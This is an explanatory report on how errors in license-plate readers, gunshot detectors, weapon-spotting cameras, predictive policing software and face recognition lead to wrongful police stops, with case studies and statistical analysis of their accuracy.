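Flock says its cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 passing plates and make more than 20 billion plate readings a month. The Institute for Justice concludes that the cameras make well over a billion inaccurate readings a month, since 7% of 20 billion is 1.4 billion. Hughes (2026), in *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working*, uses a different Flock claim of 99% accuracy and calculates 200 million mistakes.

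Neither conclusion follows, because the other 7% may include plates the cameras missed altogether, for instance when a truck blocked the view, as well as plates they misread. A missed plate produces no text and so no false alert. That failure can let a stolen car go by, but it doesn't put an innocent driver at risk. The 93% figure doesn't show how the other 7% divides between missed and misread plates. And if the 20 billion counts only plates that the cameras read, it excludes the missed ones.

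Most misreads are harmless too, because the wrong text has to match a plate on a hot list before anyone gets an alert. The number of false alerts from misreads is:

false alerts = plates that pass × share misread × share of misreads that match a hot list entry

Suppose cameras scan 20 billion plates in a month. If the software misread 1% of them and one misread in 10,000 matched a hot list entry (both rates are invented), there would be 200 million misreads and 20,000 false alerts. Only some of the alerts would lead to stops, depending on how carefully officers checked them.

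The total number of misread alerts could still be large. Roseville averaged about 42 a month. If Flock is right that Roseville is unusual, other places get fewer. But an average of four a month in each of the roughly 6,000 communities that use its cameras would come to 24,000 a month. Flock could replace this guess with data by publishing how many alerts its customers reject as misreads.

### Flock's reply that alerts are only leads

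Flock responds to these cases by saying that an alert is a lead and that it trains officers to compare the plate on the car with the one on the hot list. Police departments and vendors say the same about face searches. The argument is stronger for license plates because an officer can see the error by looking at the plate again, as with the misread 7 on Upchurch's. Checking a false face match again is less useful because the officer sees the same resemblance that misled the software.

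But comparing the plates catches only misreads. Brian Hofer, who now runs Secure Justice, a group that campaigns against government and corporate overreach, told CBS News that manual checks are necessary but not sufficient, because a correctly read plate can match an incorrect entry. An officer who carefully compared Newell's plate with the hot list would have become more confident in the alert. Different errors need different checks:

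| What went wrong | A check that could catch it | A check that would probably miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The software misread the plate | Reading the plate on the car | Asking whether the listed plate is still wanted |
| The entry is out of date | Asking the agency that made the entry | Reading the plate on the car |
| Someone typed an innocent driver's plate into the list | Comparing the entry with the original crime report | Reading the plate on the car |
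| Police found a similar car | Working out where the car was at the time of the crime | Checking whether the car is stolen |

Roseville's procedure covers the first two rows of the table. It would probably also have prevented the stop in Plymouth, since 34 10 DTM and 34 DTM are different plate numbers. It would be less reliable for the Colorado drivers, because their plates matched the entries, and an agency that checked only its own list would have confirmed that they were wanted.

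Checking the alerts was little work for Roseville, whose 1,427 alerts came to about two a day. But checks take time, and a stolen car may be gone before police finish. That delay is especially serious when someone in the car is in danger, and Roseville has not said how many wanted cars it lost this way. Carscoops reports that the city has kept the cameras and credits them with helping to solve crimes.

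## False alarms from gunshot detectors and weapon-spotting cameras

Officers can check a plate reader's alert by looking at the plate again, but when they answer a gunshot alert, the sound has ended minutes before they arrive, so they can't listen for it themselves. If nobody finds a casing, a bullet hole or a witness, the police may never learn whether anyone fired a gun.

### From a bang to a patrol car

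A detector locates a bang by comparing when it reaches several microphones. Suppose sensor A picks it up half a second before sensor B. At the speed of sound, that puts the source about 170 meters closer to A than to B. The places that fit this description form a curve on a map. A third sensor adds a second curve, and the bang came from where the two cross. More sensors help correct for echoes and wind.

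WBEZ's *Gunshots Or Fireworks?* reports that SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, installs 15 to 20 sensors per square mile and says it can locate a sound to within 65 feet. Sound travels 65 feet in about 0.06 seconds, so the sensors' timing has to be precise.

Software then classifies the sound, and an employee listens to it, looks at the waveform and decides whether to alert the police. In Fayetteville, North Carolina, this typically took about a minute. Officers there receive a location, a count of the rounds and a label such as "multiple gunshots" or "probable gunfire".

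The reviewer can catch the software's mistakes but can also add new ones. *Police jailed a man for murder; algorithm was key evidence* (2021), an Associated Press investigation published in The Independent, describes a ShotSpotter engineer's testimony about a police shooting in Rochester, New York. He said an employee had changed a sound's label from a helicopter to a bullet because the police told them to.

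ShotSpotter also misses real gunfire. In *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate*, a 2025 report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, VerBruggen writes that the system cannot reliably detect shots fired indoors, through a suppressor or from very small-caliber guns. He cites an analysis by the newspaper South Side Weekly, which found that ShotSpotter missed about 20% of outdoor gunshots within range of its sensors in Chicago.

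### What officers expect on arrival

Gunshot detectors send New York police officers to reports of active gunfire about 22 times a day, according to Brooklyn Defender Services, a public defender organization that obtained the police department's records. The officers drive there with lights and sirens on, prepared to meet a gunman. On most of these trips they find no sign of a shooting, but they may well encounter people who happen to be outside.

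Daniel Ortiz says he was one of those people. According to the *Civil Rights Class Action Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2022), which he and others filed against Chicago, he was finishing his family's laundry outside a laundromat in April 2021 when two officers answering an alert stopped, frisked and handcuffed him. They found nothing to support the alert, but then searched his car and arrested him on drug charges, which a court dismissed the next day. The complaint also cites the city inspector general's finding that Chicago officers detained more than 2,400 people over about a year and a half because of an alert or an area's history of alerts. That history is weak grounds for suspicion if nobody knows how many of the earlier alerts were real.

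Police do not seem to treat people more harshly after a detector alert than after a 911 call about gunfire. In *I studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City* (2024), the criminologist Eric Piza reports that alerts and 911 calls led to stops and arrests at similar rates in Chicago. But the detectors send police to many scenes nobody reported. Only about 25% of Chicago's alerts in 2024 had a matching 911 call, so even with the same rate of stops per visit, the detectors would lead to more stops overall.

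People can also be harmed when an alert is correct. In March 2021, both ShotSpotter and a 911 caller reported gunfire in Chicago, and an officer chased 13-year-old Adam Toledo into an alley. Toledo threw away a gun and raised his hands, and the officer shot and killed him less than a second after he let go of the gun. VerBruggen argues that the technology only provides information and does not dictate how police respond. But he recommends teaching officers how rarely an alert leads to evidence, so that they don't act aggressively toward everyone nearby.

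### Why an unconfirmed alert may still be correct

New York's records cover 75,266 gunshot alerts from March 2015 to August 2024. Police confirmed 16.57% of them, or about 12,500. They marked the other roughly 62,800 "FALSE", but according to Brooklyn Defender Services, that label means only that police had not confirmed the alert. Police may fail to confirm a real shooting because the shooter used a revolver, which doesn't eject casings, or picked the casings up, or because officers missed them in the dark.

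The records therefore can't give ShotSpotter's accuracy, only limits on it:

confirmed alerts ÷ all alerts ≤ share that were gunfire ≤ 1 − (alerts shown to be false ÷ all alerts)

Calculating the upper limit requires a separate count of alerts that police showed to be false. New York's nine-year records don't include this count, but an audit of one month and an analysis from Winston-Salem, North Carolina, do. VerBruggen gives figures from both.

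| Place and period | Confirmed | Neither confirmed nor shown to be false | Shown to be false | Possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, June 2023 | 13% | 82% | 5% | 13% to 95% |
| Winston-Salem, from August 2021 | 43.3% | 53.5% | 1% | 43% to 99% |

If 5% of New York's alerts were false in every month, the nine-year accuracy was between 16.57% and 95%. Critics and supporters of the detectors each tend to pick one end of such ranges. The Record's *Police records show ShotSpotter is wildly inaccurate in New York City* treats the unconfirmed alerts as errors. A study that ShotSpotter commissioned found more than 97% accuracy, but it relied on police to report errors, so an alert that turned up no evidence of gunfire counted as correct unless someone identified the source of the noise.

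Even the lower limit is uncertain, because New York police could count an alert as confirmed on the basis of a 911 call reporting gunfire. The caller and the software can both mistake the same fireworks for gunfire, so the call is not independent confirmation.

Some evidence suggests that there are more false alarms than have been proven. New York's alerts rise by 200% to 250% around July 4, and the confirmed share drops. Fireworks probably account for much of the increase, though some people fire guns to celebrate. In Boston, the ACLU of Massachusetts linked 16% of alerts to fireworks, balloons, backfiring vehicles and other city sounds, which puts accuracy there at no more than 84%.

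Most published tests measure how much gunfire the system misses, not how often it raises false alarms. In the tests VerBruggen cites, it identified between 70% and more than 99% of test shots. To measure false alarms, a city could set off both fireworks and guns near the sensors without telling the reviewers which was which. According to the Chicago complaint, nobody has ever tested how well ShotSpotter distinguishes gunfire from fireworks.

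### The reviews in Chicago and New York

Chicago's Office of Inspector General reviewed the city's ShotSpotter system in *CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), three years before the city switched it off. The office found that police responded to 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021, but only 41,830 had a recorded outcome. About 9% of the responses produced evidence of a gun crime. Chicago's test was narrower than New York's because the evidence had to point to a crime, so the difference between the two percentages doesn't show that New York's sensors worked better.

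Brooklyn Defender Services argues that confirmation rates are low in every city, so poor police work is unlikely to explain them. But the rates vary widely, from 8.2% in an Indianapolis trial that included a rival system to 43.3% in Winston-Salem. Part of the difference must come from how carefully officers search and what they count as confirmation.

The New York City comptroller, Brad Lander, audited the police department's use of ShotSpotter in 2024. The June 2023 figures in the table come from his audit, in which 122 of 940 alerts were confirmed shootings. He also found that ShotSpotter generally met its contract's target of missing no more than 10% of known gunfire. But the department's performance standard ignored false alarms. In the formula that Brooklyn Defender Services reproduces, the score is essentially:

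published alerts ÷ (published alerts + missed gunfire)

False alarms raise this score. Suppose the system reports 80 real shootings and misses 20, for a score of 80%. If it also reports 900 fireworks as gunfire, the score becomes 980 ÷ 1,000, or 98%.

The audit did find that police responded to alerts 1 minute and 38 seconds faster than to 911 calls about outdoor gunfire, although the public had been told the difference was about five minutes. The department told The Record that ShotSpotter "remains an integral tool" against gun violence.

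### Fayetteville and the value of a 911 call

The most useful recent evaluation separates alerts by whether a resident also called 911. *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* (Gettleman and Kendall, 2025), a Duke University study commissioned by the city, compared the 18 months before the sensors went live with the 18 months after. The sensors covered three zones of about one square mile each. The study counted an alert as confirmed if police recorded any evidence, witness, victim, arrest or report.

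| What police recorded | Alert with a 911 call (204) | Alert alone (771) |
|---|---|---|
| Any confirmation | 67.2% | 23.7% |
| Shell casings | 52.5% | 16.5% |
| A witness | 28.4% | 7.4% |
| An arrest | 9.8% | 1.8% |
| An identified victim | 12.3% | 0.5% |

Residents may be better than the software at recognizing gunfire, but they are also more likely to call about a long burst of shots or a wounded person, and those scenes leave more evidence. About half of the alerts that no one called about were for a single round, which would be harder to confirm even if every alert were real.

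Gettleman and Kendall could not determine how often police confirmed 911 calls that came without an alert, because nobody had kept usable records. They found that 18.0% of these calls and 17.8% of alerts without a call received an incident number, which suggests that both were about equally likely to lead to a police report. In a stricter comparison, 5.8% of the calls but only 1.5% of the alerts matched a case in the city's public data on crimes against people. Gunfire that hits nobody may not appear in those data, so the second comparison partly measures how serious the gunfire was.

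Officers arrived about two minutes sooner after an alert than after a 911 call, and nearly all of that difference came before they set off. The department's rules tell officers to watch the ShotSpotter app and go to an alert without waiting for a dispatcher, so the rules may explain as much of the time saved as the sensors do.

Gettleman and Kendall suggest giving lower priority to single-shot and "probable gunfire" alerts that come without a 911 call. This would send fewer armed officers to false alarms, but at some risk to a victim whom nobody else has reported.

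### Faster police, but no fewer shootings

Piza and his colleagues used more than 15 years of data from Chicago and Kansas City to compare areas with sensors to similar areas without them. In Kansas City, alerts came an average of 93 seconds before the first 911 call. Officers in both cities stopped their cars closer to the reported gunfire after an alert. Kansas City police collected about 30% more ballistic evidence in the area with sensors, according to Gettleman and Kendall's summary, and Chicago police recovered more guns.

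Neither city solved more shootings or had fewer of them as a result. Reports of gunfire from Kansas City's sensor area were 15% more likely to be "unfounded", meaning police could not confirm them. (Gettleman and Kendall give 18%.) Piza names false alarms as one possible explanation but had no data to test it.

VerBruggen replies that such studies can miss small benefits. The estimated effect on fatal shootings in Kansas City, for example, ranges from a 23% fall to a 30% rise. He also points out that Chicago and New York each spent about $10 million a year or less on ShotSpotter, while the US Department of Transportation values a life at almost $14 million, so preventing one killing a year could cover the cost. He has a fair point that the studies can't rule out a small benefit, but the Kansas City range also includes a rise in deaths.

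False alarms can also hurt people who need the police for something else. VerBruggen describes a Chicago study that found dispatchers took 22% longer to send officers to other top-priority 911 calls after the city introduced ShotSpotter, and that those calls became less likely to end in an arrest.

SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* claims that only 12% of gunfire leads to a 911 call, so police would never hear about most of it without detectors. But the 2016 study behind that figure counted ShotSpotter's detections as gunfire. If half of them were fireworks, and residents called only about real shots, the figure would be 24%. Much gunfire does seem to go unreported, but this study is not evidence that the alerts are accurate.

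The company also claims that ShotSpotter saved about 85 lives a year in Chicago. University of Chicago researchers compared shootings on either side of police district boundaries and found that victims were about 4 percentage points less likely to die where there were sensors. Applied to 2,124 shootings in 2023, that comes to 85 lives. The researchers published this in a newspaper opinion piece and put the chance that the technology saves lives on this scale at roughly three in four. In Piza's most precise Chicago estimate, each district with sensors had at best 0.7 fewer fatal shootings in total, or about ten fewer across all 14. The gap between the two estimates is very large, though both could be right because Piza's data end in 2019.

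Chicago's own records point to a smaller benefit. In 2024, before the city switched the system off that September, officers aided gunshot victims after 160 alerts, only eight of which had no matching 911 call. Even when someone also calls, an alert can save a victim by bringing help sooner or to the right address.

### The case against Michael Williams

On May 31, 2020, Michael Williams, 65, gave a ride to Safarian Herring, 25, whom he had seen around his Chicago neighborhood. Williams told police that another vehicle pulled up beside them and someone in it shot Herring. Williams drove Herring to a hospital, where Herring died a few days later.

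Police arrested Williams that August. CBS News reports that investigators found inconsistencies in his account, and that the key evidence was a bang ShotSpotter recorded near the intersection of 63rd Street and Stony Island Avenue. Prosecutors argued that Williams had fired inside his own car. They also had video of another car at the intersection, and its windows appeared to be closed. The police report listed no motive, eyewitness or recovered gun.

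The first of two widely known criticisms of the alert was that the software had initially labeled the sound a firework. According to SoundThinking's *Motion for Leave to File Surreply* (2022), a human reviewer changed the label to a gunshot within a minute. The reviewer was probably right, since somebody shot Herring.

The second criticism was that the company later moved the gunshot's location by a mile, to where Williams was driving. The Associated Press first reported that an engineer had changed the address, then published a clarification after seeing the full alert. The coordinates had always pointed to the same intersection. They were within a large park whose official address was about a mile away, and the company's first report had used that address.

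A more serious problem was that police and prosecutors treated a probably correct alert as evidence that the shot was fired inside the car. A system that locates a bang to within 65 feet can't distinguish a shot inside a car from one fired in the next lane. ShotSpotter also warned in its contract with Chicago that the system could not reliably detect gunfire inside vehicles. If anything, a clear recording slightly favored Williams's account, because a shot outside the car would have been easier to detect.

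Williams had spent nearly 11 months in jail when prosecutors dropped the case in July 2021, saying they had insufficient evidence. Dropping the case did not establish who killed Herring. In March 2026, WTTW News' *A Chicago Man Was Charged With Murder Based on a ShotSpotter Alert* reported that Chicago would pay Williams $500,000, without any finding that the city was responsible.

The two sides disagree about why the case collapsed. SoundThinking (2026) says that it contacted prosecutors on its own initiative to tell them the recording did not support their theory, and that the defense had failed to raise the issue. Williams says in his complaint that his lawyers challenged the ShotSpotter evidence in court and prosecutors withdrew it instead of defending it. SoundThinking also notes that ShotSpotter does not appear in the arrest report. But the company also says prosecutors withdrew the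 case once they understood the recording's limits, which suggests that the recording had been important to the case. The warning was already in the city's contract when police arrested Williams.

### A student with a bag of chips in Baltimore County

Weapon-spotting software at least gives people a picture to check. Baltimore County's public schools use Omnilert, which searches frames from thousands of school cameras for people and the objects around them. District safety staff review the image in each alert, then either cancel the alert or validate it and call the police.

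On October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Police officers pulled up, pointed guns at him and ordered him to the ground, according to The Baltimore Banner. They handcuffed and searched him and found only the chip bag.

The district published a timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025):

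- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert sent the alert.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** Two school safety officials and a staff member from the county police reviewed the image and canceled the alert.
- **7:17 p.m.** The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours.
- **7:23 p.m.** Officers arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

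Accounts differ on why the software mistakenly detected a gun. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The Baltimore Banner reported that Maryland's inspector general for education attributed the error to the position and angle of Allen's hand. He was holding an unidentified object near his hip or pocket that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. The reviewers recognized the mistake within two minutes.

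Police still came because canceling the alert did not stop others from calling them. Omnilert had sent the alert to 15 people, including the principal, before anyone had checked it. The district says such copies are for awareness only. The principal opened the link in a text message, zoomed in on the image and did not notice that three people, one of whom worked for the same police department, had canceled the alert. Officers then set out in response to a report of a person with a weapon, which was based on the canceled alert.

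School officials and Omnilert both said the technology had worked as intended, which may be true of the software. The system has sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. At that rate, reviewers would forward fewer than ten of every 1,000 alerts to the police and reject more than 990. If 1% of the rejected alerts still reached the police, officers would respond to about ten more, and at least half of their responses would be to alerts a reviewer had already rejected. The schools therefore depend on reviewers to catch false alarms, and on everyone who receives an alert to wait for the review.

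The district said staff were trained before the system went live, but the inspector general could not verify this because there were no attendance logs. The inspector general recommended regular training, a review of how many people receive alerts, and use of the Omnilert app instead of text messages. Sending principals only validated alerts would have prevented this stop. But in a real attack, the principal would learn of the gunman a minute or two later, or not at all if the reviewers made a mistake.

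## How crime predictions direct police at people and neighborhoods

A crime prediction concerns something that has not happened and may never happen, so officers have nothing to check when they arrive. A gunshot alert, by contrast, begins with an actual noise, even if the noise was a firework. Predictions more often send officers back to the same blocks and homes than lead them to arrest one person in mistake for another, which seldom happens.

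### Maps of places and lists of people

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, give the formula behind PredPol's crime maps. The expected rate of crime in square *n* of the map at time *t* is:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the square's usual rate, and the sum adds a term for each past crime in the square, which occurred at time tᵢ. Each crime leads on average to θ more, and ω controls how fast the extra risk fades. With the invented values θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1 per day, a burglary raises the expected rate by 0.02 crimes a day at first and by about half as much a week later. The software flags the squares with the highest rates. In a Los Angeles trial, officers got a daily map of 20 squares, each 500 feet on a side, to patrol when they had time.

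Some crime prediction programs list and score individual people rather than neighborhoods. The data can include a person's arrests, what happened to people arrested with them and, in Pasco County, Florida, school grades. Officers use the scores to decide whose home to visit or, after a shooting, whom to suspect.

### How patrols distort the record

Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but police happen to have recorded 11 incidents in A and 10 in B. Each day, the department sends its only patrol to the district with more recorded incidents. It records only what the patrol sees, which would be one incident a day in either district.

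| Day | Recorded in A | Recorded in B | A's share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 10 | 52% |
| 10 | 21 | 10 | 68% |
| 100 | 111 | 10 | 92% |
| 365 | 376 | 10 | 97% |

The patrol never visits B, so nobody records the crime there. After a year, A appears to have almost 38 times as much crime as B, even though the department has followed its data correctly every day. This is a *feedback loop*, in which police look where the prediction sends them and what they find there becomes the data for the next prediction.

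Real departments spread their patrols more widely. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a milder rule, under which a district's chance of getting the patrol equals its share of recorded crimes. It models the record as an urn of red and black balls, with one color for each of two districts. Each day the department draws a ball, sends the patrol to the district of that color and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same color.

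When crime is equal, each district's share of patrols settles at a level that depends on the starting record and early luck. From a start of 11 and 10, A could easily end up with anywhere from 30% to 75% of the patrols, and the department would never learn that the districts have equal crime. If crime differs even slightly, so that patrols find it on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the second district eventually gets every patrol.

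With rates that close, the loop would take a very long time to reach that outcome. In the model, the ratio between the two records grows with roughly the eleventh root of the longer record, so a thousandfold increase in recorded crime would not quite double the ratio. The loop runs faster if crime rates differ more or if old records expire, as PredPol's did. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days using drug-crime estimates for two parts of Oakland, California, and let old records gradually drop out. All the patrols ended up in the area with more crime, which had only 56.7% of the total.

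One proposed correction is to discard more of the incidents that patrols discover in heavily patrolled districts. If 90% of patrols go to one district and 10% to another, the department discards 90% of the incidents that patrols discover in the first and 10% of those they discover in the second. In simulations, this brought the predictions close to the true rates.

Police records can also start out far more lopsided than 11 to 10. Lum and Isaac (2016) reported in *To predict and serve?* that two clusters of largely poor, non-white neighborhoods in Oakland had about 200 times as many drug arrests in 2010 as areas outside them. Estimates from a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011, and it flagged the places where police had already recorded the most drug crime.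 They then assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed those extra crimes back into the data. The gap in predicted rates between the flagged places and the rest kept growing. These results come from a simulation, and no real patrols in Oakland followed the predictions.

### Do victims' reports break the loop?

PredPol objected that it left drug crimes out of its predictions because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. It predicted crimes such as burglary and car theft, which police mostly learn about from the public. Brantingham and colleagues accept that a feedback loop may still be possible, but say it would lead police back to places where residents are calling for help.

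Suppose residents of each of the two districts in the example also report one crime a day. After a year the record has 741 incidents in A and 375 in B, so A seems to have twice as much crime instead of 38 times as much. If the department leaves out everything its patrols find, it removes the feedback loop, and the totals are 376 and 375.

Ensign and colleagues likewise found that residents' reports weaken the feedback loop without removing it. When reports and crimes discovered by patrols are weighted equally, their formula sends about 60% of patrols to the busier part of Oakland, close to the correct 56.7%. PredPol's reply therefore answers the most alarming version of the argument well, as long as residents report crime at the same rate everywhere.

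A model trained on reported crimes can underestimate crime in districts where victims are less likely to go to the police. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated crime in Bogotá, Colombia, in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. They used a survey in which 13% of victims in the district of Usaquén had gone to the police, compared with 28% in Kennedy. They trained a model similar to PredPol's only on the reported crimes and had it pick 50 hot spots a day, each a square kilometer. It placed only about a fifth of the correct number of hot spots in Usaquén and 26% too many in Kennedy.

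Dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate brought the number of hot spots closer to the truth, but the model still often picked the wrong squares. To fix that, a city would need to know the reporting rate for every square. The simulation has no feedback loop, so the error persists without growing. It would harm Usaquén by sending too few police there.

A department that gives up prediction software may go back to ordinary hot-spot maps, which show where recorded crime is densest. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, compared the two over 300 simulated days with crime data from Baltimore. The PredPol model detected the most crime in seven of eight scenarios, and in six it treated neighborhoods most equally on average, but its patrols became more uneven over time in all eight. Patrols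 also became more uneven in six scenarios with a map of the past month's crime and in three with a map that used a longer history, so drawing the maps without a vendor's software would not have protected Baltimore from the loop. The unevenness grew less steadily than in the urn model because real crime moved around the city.

None of these simulations accounts for the possibility that patrols prevent crime. If patrols do prevent crime, a heavily patrolled district adds fewer incidents to the record, which weakens the feedback loop. Field trials have had mixed results. Akpinar and colleagues cite one in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no statistical evidence of a reduction in crime, and one in Pittsburgh that found a 34% drop in serious violent crime in temporary hot spots. Officers in the Pittsburgh trial made four arrests in 20,000 patrols.

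The Los Angeles trial gives the best evidence on arrests. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three police divisions received boxes drawn up by either the software or a human analyst. The source was chosen at random each day, and the officers did not know which it was. They made about twice as many arrests in the software's boxes as in the analyst's. But the software's boxes also had more crime, and the number of arrests per crime was about the same in two divisions and lower in the third. Total arrests in the divisions did not rise.

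Brantingham co-founded PredPol, so the trial is not independent evidence, though its random assignment makes it stronger evidence than any of the simulations. The trial did not measure stops and searches that ended without an arrest, which are the harm an innocent person in a flagged area is most likely to suffer.

### The predictions nobody used in Plainfield

Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, bought PredPol's software for $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for a second. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 of the software's predictions from February to December 2018 with the crimes people later reported. Each prediction named a type of crime, a place and a shift of 11 hours and 15 minutes. Fewer than 100 were right, a success rate below 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1%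 for burglaries.

Most of the predictions were bound to be wrong, although The Markup treats the misses as proof that the software failed. The software made about 80 predictions a day, and the city never had more than 22 reported crimes of all types in a day. If each crime could match only one prediction, at least 58 of the 80 would have missed even on the day with the most reported crimes. A prediction also counted as a miss if the crime went unreported, or if no crime happened during that shift in a place that really was riskier than average.

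A fairer test would compare the software's places with places picked by an analyst or at random. In the Los Angeles trial, which compared it with analysts, the software predicted about twice as much crime as they did. Even so, an officer in Plainfield who went to a predicted place expecting the predicted crime would have been wrong more than 99 times in 100, so a person's presence there is almost worthless as a reason to stop them.

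In Plainfield the errors apparently harmed nobody, because police say they never used the software to direct patrols. Officers passed through 129 of the predicted places, which the department calls a coincidence. Captain David Guarino said the department got rid of the software because it had hardly used it.

The Markup also asked 37 other departments whether any arrest had resulted directly from one of the company's predictions, and none could name one. National associations of defense lawyers and prosecutors could not recall a trial that had resulted from a prediction. Such arrests may still have happened, since only two of the 38 departments supplied any data on when officers had patrolled the predicted places.

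PredPol, by then called Geolitica, planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the company behind ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to Resource Router, SoundThinking's own patrol software. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's crime-prediction code, but it had acquired another prediction product, HunchLab, in 2018.

Current use of crime predictions is hard to trace because they have become an optional part of larger patrol systems. San Ramon, California, for example, chose a version of Geolitica's product without them. Baltimore appears to have kept using predictions. Semsar and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that its police have used predictive models since about 2018, but they didn't name a product.

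### Chicago's list of likely victims and shooters

In March 2013 Chicago police began a pilot of the Strategic Subject List, which ranked people by their risk of involvement in gun violence. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood 2016) evaluated the pilot for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The first version of the model counted how many people arrested with the person being scored had later become homicide victims. It also counted victims who had been arrested with any of those fellow arrestees, so a person could get a high score because of what had happened to other people.

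The formula estimated people's risk of being killed, not of killing someone. Police reviewed the results, chose 426 people and sent their names to district commanders with almost no guidance on what to do. Most commanders told officers to contact the people on the list, either by visiting their homes or when officers came across them.

Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old on the list, had no violent criminal record and no recent contact with police, according to Lum and Isaac. A police commander came to his home in late 2013 and warned him not to commit any more crimes.

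Saunders and colleagues compared the people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Over the following year:

- People on the list were about 50% more likely to have police record a contact with them.
- They were no less likely to be shot or killed, and the list had no detectable effect on the city's homicides, which were already falling.
- They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting.

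The last result is uncertain because it rests on nine people from the list and five from the comparison group, and the published standard error implies a range from about 1.2 to 6.7. It was also the only significant difference among the five outcomes tested. Police said they looked through the list for suspects after a shooting, which is a plausible explanation for the result. Some or all of the nine may have been guilty, and Saunders and colleagues suggest that the list may have helped police identify more shooters. But the practice made suspects of people the formula had picked out as likely victims.

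McDaniel could not have proved his score wrong. An alibi can disprove a false face match, but his score was about a crime that nobody had committed yet. If he stayed out of trouble, police could say that their warning had worked, or that he had been at high risk and was lucky.

The predictions can only be tested across the whole list. Three of the 426 people on it, or 0.7%, were killed within the year. That was far above the 0.003% for Chicago residents without a criminal record, but 402 of the city's 405 homicide victims were not on the list. The model's developers later said that 29% of the top 400 people in an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months, a much better result that still left 71% who were not known to be involved.

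The program grew far beyond the pilot. One version held records on 398,684 people, according to the online magazine Filter. Police used the scores to choose raid targets, and the scores also appeared in arrest records, according to KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*. Some people on the list had never been charged with a violent crime or illegal gun possession.

Chicago ended its predictive risk model program on November 1, 2019. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) puts the federal grants for the models at $3.8 million. The Inspector General identified problems including unreliable scores, poorly trained officers and a lack of controls.

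### Home visits in Pasco County

In Pasco County, the sheriff's office used software to flag people as likely to break the law, and deputies then routinely checked on them at home. The program began in 2011, according to Southern Legal Counsel, a legal group that led a lawsuit for the program's records. A Tampa Bay Times investigation found that deputies regularly arrived unannounced and demanded entry, according to the Institute for Justice (2021).

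The office also labeled students "at risk" if they got one D in a semester, had three or four absences in a quarter, or had been victims of certain crimes, according to Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff's Office Agrees To End 'Predictive Policing' Program That Targeted Students*.

The program also affected relatives of people on the list. After it flagged Darlene Deegan's son, who was addicted to opioids, deputies came to her house repeatedly over three years and demanded to know where he was, according to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024). She also received $3,000 in fines for minor code violations, allegedly because she would not cooperate. Other families got tickets for tall grass or missing house numbers. The Institute for Justice quotes a former deputy who said the orders were to "make their lives miserable until they move or sue."

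Robert Jones said deputies visited his home hundreds of times between May 2015 and May 2016, according to FOX 13's *Pasco Sheriff's Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*. They arrested him six times and his teenage son 16 times. The deputies had correctly identified both of them, but each visit was another chance to find a violation or start an argument that ended in an arrest. If a score counts arrests, visits like these can create a feedback loop for a single family, much as patrols can for a district.

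Deegan and three other residents, represented by the Institute for Justice, sued in March 2021, arguing that the program violated their First, Fourth and Fourteenth Amendment rights. The sheriff fought the case for more than three years before settling on December 4, 2024, on the eve of trial. He admitted that the program had led to repeated constitutional violations and pledged never to resume it, according to the institute's *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024). The settlement did not require the residents to prove that anyone's score was wrong. It was for $105,000, according to 101.5 Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff's Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*.

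## Which groups are misidentified most

In most of the known cases where US police arrested the wrong person after a face search, that person was Black. Biased software, which people usually blame, is part of the explanation. Better software would fix that bias, but not the extra false matches a group can get because police search for its members more often or because the photo database holds more pictures of them.

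### How modest disparities multiply

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives a formula for the software's part of the problem:

number of false matches = who gets searched × false match rates × who is in the gallery

In NIST's example, a gallery holds photos of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The algorithm falsely matches one in 100,000 pairs of women but only one in 10 million pairs of men. If police run 1,000 searches for women and 1,000 for men, none of whom are in the gallery, they should expect about 200 false matches to women and 8 to men.

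Other disparities arise before and after the search. Cameras are more common in some neighborhoods, which affects whose faces become probe images. Witnesses find it harder to tell apart faces of another race. *Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias in Memory for Faces* (Meissner and Brigham, 2001) combined decades of experiments and found that people were about 1.4 times as likely to correctly recognize a face of their own race as one of another race. They were about 1.6 times as likely to mistake a stranger for someone they had seen if the stranger was of another race. Officers may also treat one group more harshly during an arrest.

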